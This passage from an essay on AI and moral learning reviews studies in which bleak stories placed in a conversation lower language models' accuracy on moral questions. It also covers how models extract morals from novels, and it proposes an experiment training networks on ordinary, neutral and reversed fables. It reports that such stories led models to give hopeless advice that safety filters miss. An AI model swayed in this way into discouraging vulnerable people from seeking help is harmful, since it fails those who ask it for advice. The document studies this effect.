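Stories that a user includes in a conversation can affect a model without further training. In *Bad company corrupts good morals*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave language models long, bleak narratives about bullying, betrayal and corrupt institutions, then tested them on standard questions about right and wrong. Average accuracy fell by 12% to 31%, with the largest falls on ambiguous cases and cases involving vulnerable people. First-person narratives lowered accuracy more than third-person ones.

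The stories also affected the models' advice. When a bullied student asks what to do, a model's usual suggestion is to talk to a teacher or parent. After the bleak stories, its answer might be that most people only watch and that it may be safer not to expect help. Such advice is hard for a filter to catch because it doesn't break any obvious safety rule.

Stories about bullying and abandonment mainly led to hopelessness, while stories about corruption led to cynicism about institutions. This difference suggests that the content mattered, although a long passage on any subject might distract a model and lower its score. A story in a conversation does not change a model's weights, and a new conversation begins without it. The models therefore kept whatever moral knowledge their training had given them but applied it less well, rather than learning something false from the stories.

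This is roughly the opposite of what Carroll thinks good fiction does. Prior training only partly protected the models, much as prior convictions only partly protect human readers.

### The morals that models find

A pretrained model's existing moral ideas may also limit what it takes from a new story. In *Lessons Without Borders*, Wu and Piper (2026) used translation software to put Wikipedia plot summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries, into all 14 of the countries' languages. They asked residents of those countries who spoke the languages for the moral of each story, and compared the 588 answers with those of several language models. People can reasonably disagree about a story's moral. After the fable in which an ant refuses to feed a grasshopper who did not save for the winter, one reader may conclude that hard work pays off and another that those who have food should share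 it.

The best models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave morals that were close to typical human ones, and people often preferred them. But the models' answers varied less between languages and drew on fewer values. For a Korean novel, GPT-4o offered morals about love and self-sacrifice in both Hungarian and Japanese, while people in Germany and the Netherlands wrote about fate. Human answers did not differ greatly by culture either, since two people who shared a language gave only slightly more similar morals than two who did not. The models' main shortcoming therefore seems to be a lack of variety, more than errors about any particular culture.

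This is a problem for Riedl and Harrison's hope that a machine could learn a culture's values by reading its stories. A model that finds self-sacrifice in a Korean novel because it finds it in most novels has learned little about Korea. It may have understood the story well, but it applied values it already had. Some people in the experiments on children's stories did something similar when they "remembered" sophisticated moral arguments that were not there.

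### The missing comparison

None of these studies takes networks with no earlier exposure to moral talk and compares one trained on moral stories with an otherwise identical one that was not. The fable generator makes such an experiment possible. A researcher could start three networks from the same random weights. The first would train on ordinary fables. The second would train on stories with the same animals and settings in which nobody does anything good or bad, such as one about a fox who gets lost in fog. The third would train on reversed fables, where cheats prosper and the narrator approves.

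The test should use new cases about people and include pairs that are similar but not identical, as Hills's definition requires. The networks would not need to answer questions, because a researcher could compare the probabilities they assign to "she was right to share" and "she was wrong to share". The Romanian project checked its model's grammar in the same way, by seeing which of two phrases the model assigned a higher probability.

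If the first network did better than the second, it would have acquired from stories alone at least the ability to sort cases. If the third learned the reversed verdicts just as easily, stories could apparently give such a learner moral opinions but no way to tell good ones from bad. The researcher could then give the same fables to pretrained models. If these needed far fewer fables than the random networks, and were harder to train on the reversed ones, they would be drawing on what they already had, as Carroll thinks human readers do.

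The hardest part would be keeping moral talk out of the second network's stories. Tice and colleagues used a list of terms to remove most text about AI, and the list flagged about 9% of their pretraining documents. Moral talk is much more widespread, because ordinary words such as "thief", "promise", "rude" and "friend" carry some of it. A network that had never seen such words might not understand enough English to follow the test. A small network might also fail for reasons unrelated to morality, just as the eight-year-olds who missed the point of "Kim" may have had trouble generalising from any story. So before concluding anything from a network's failure to draw a moral lesson, the researcher would need to check that it could draw a non-moral one, such as that foxes who set out in fog get lost.
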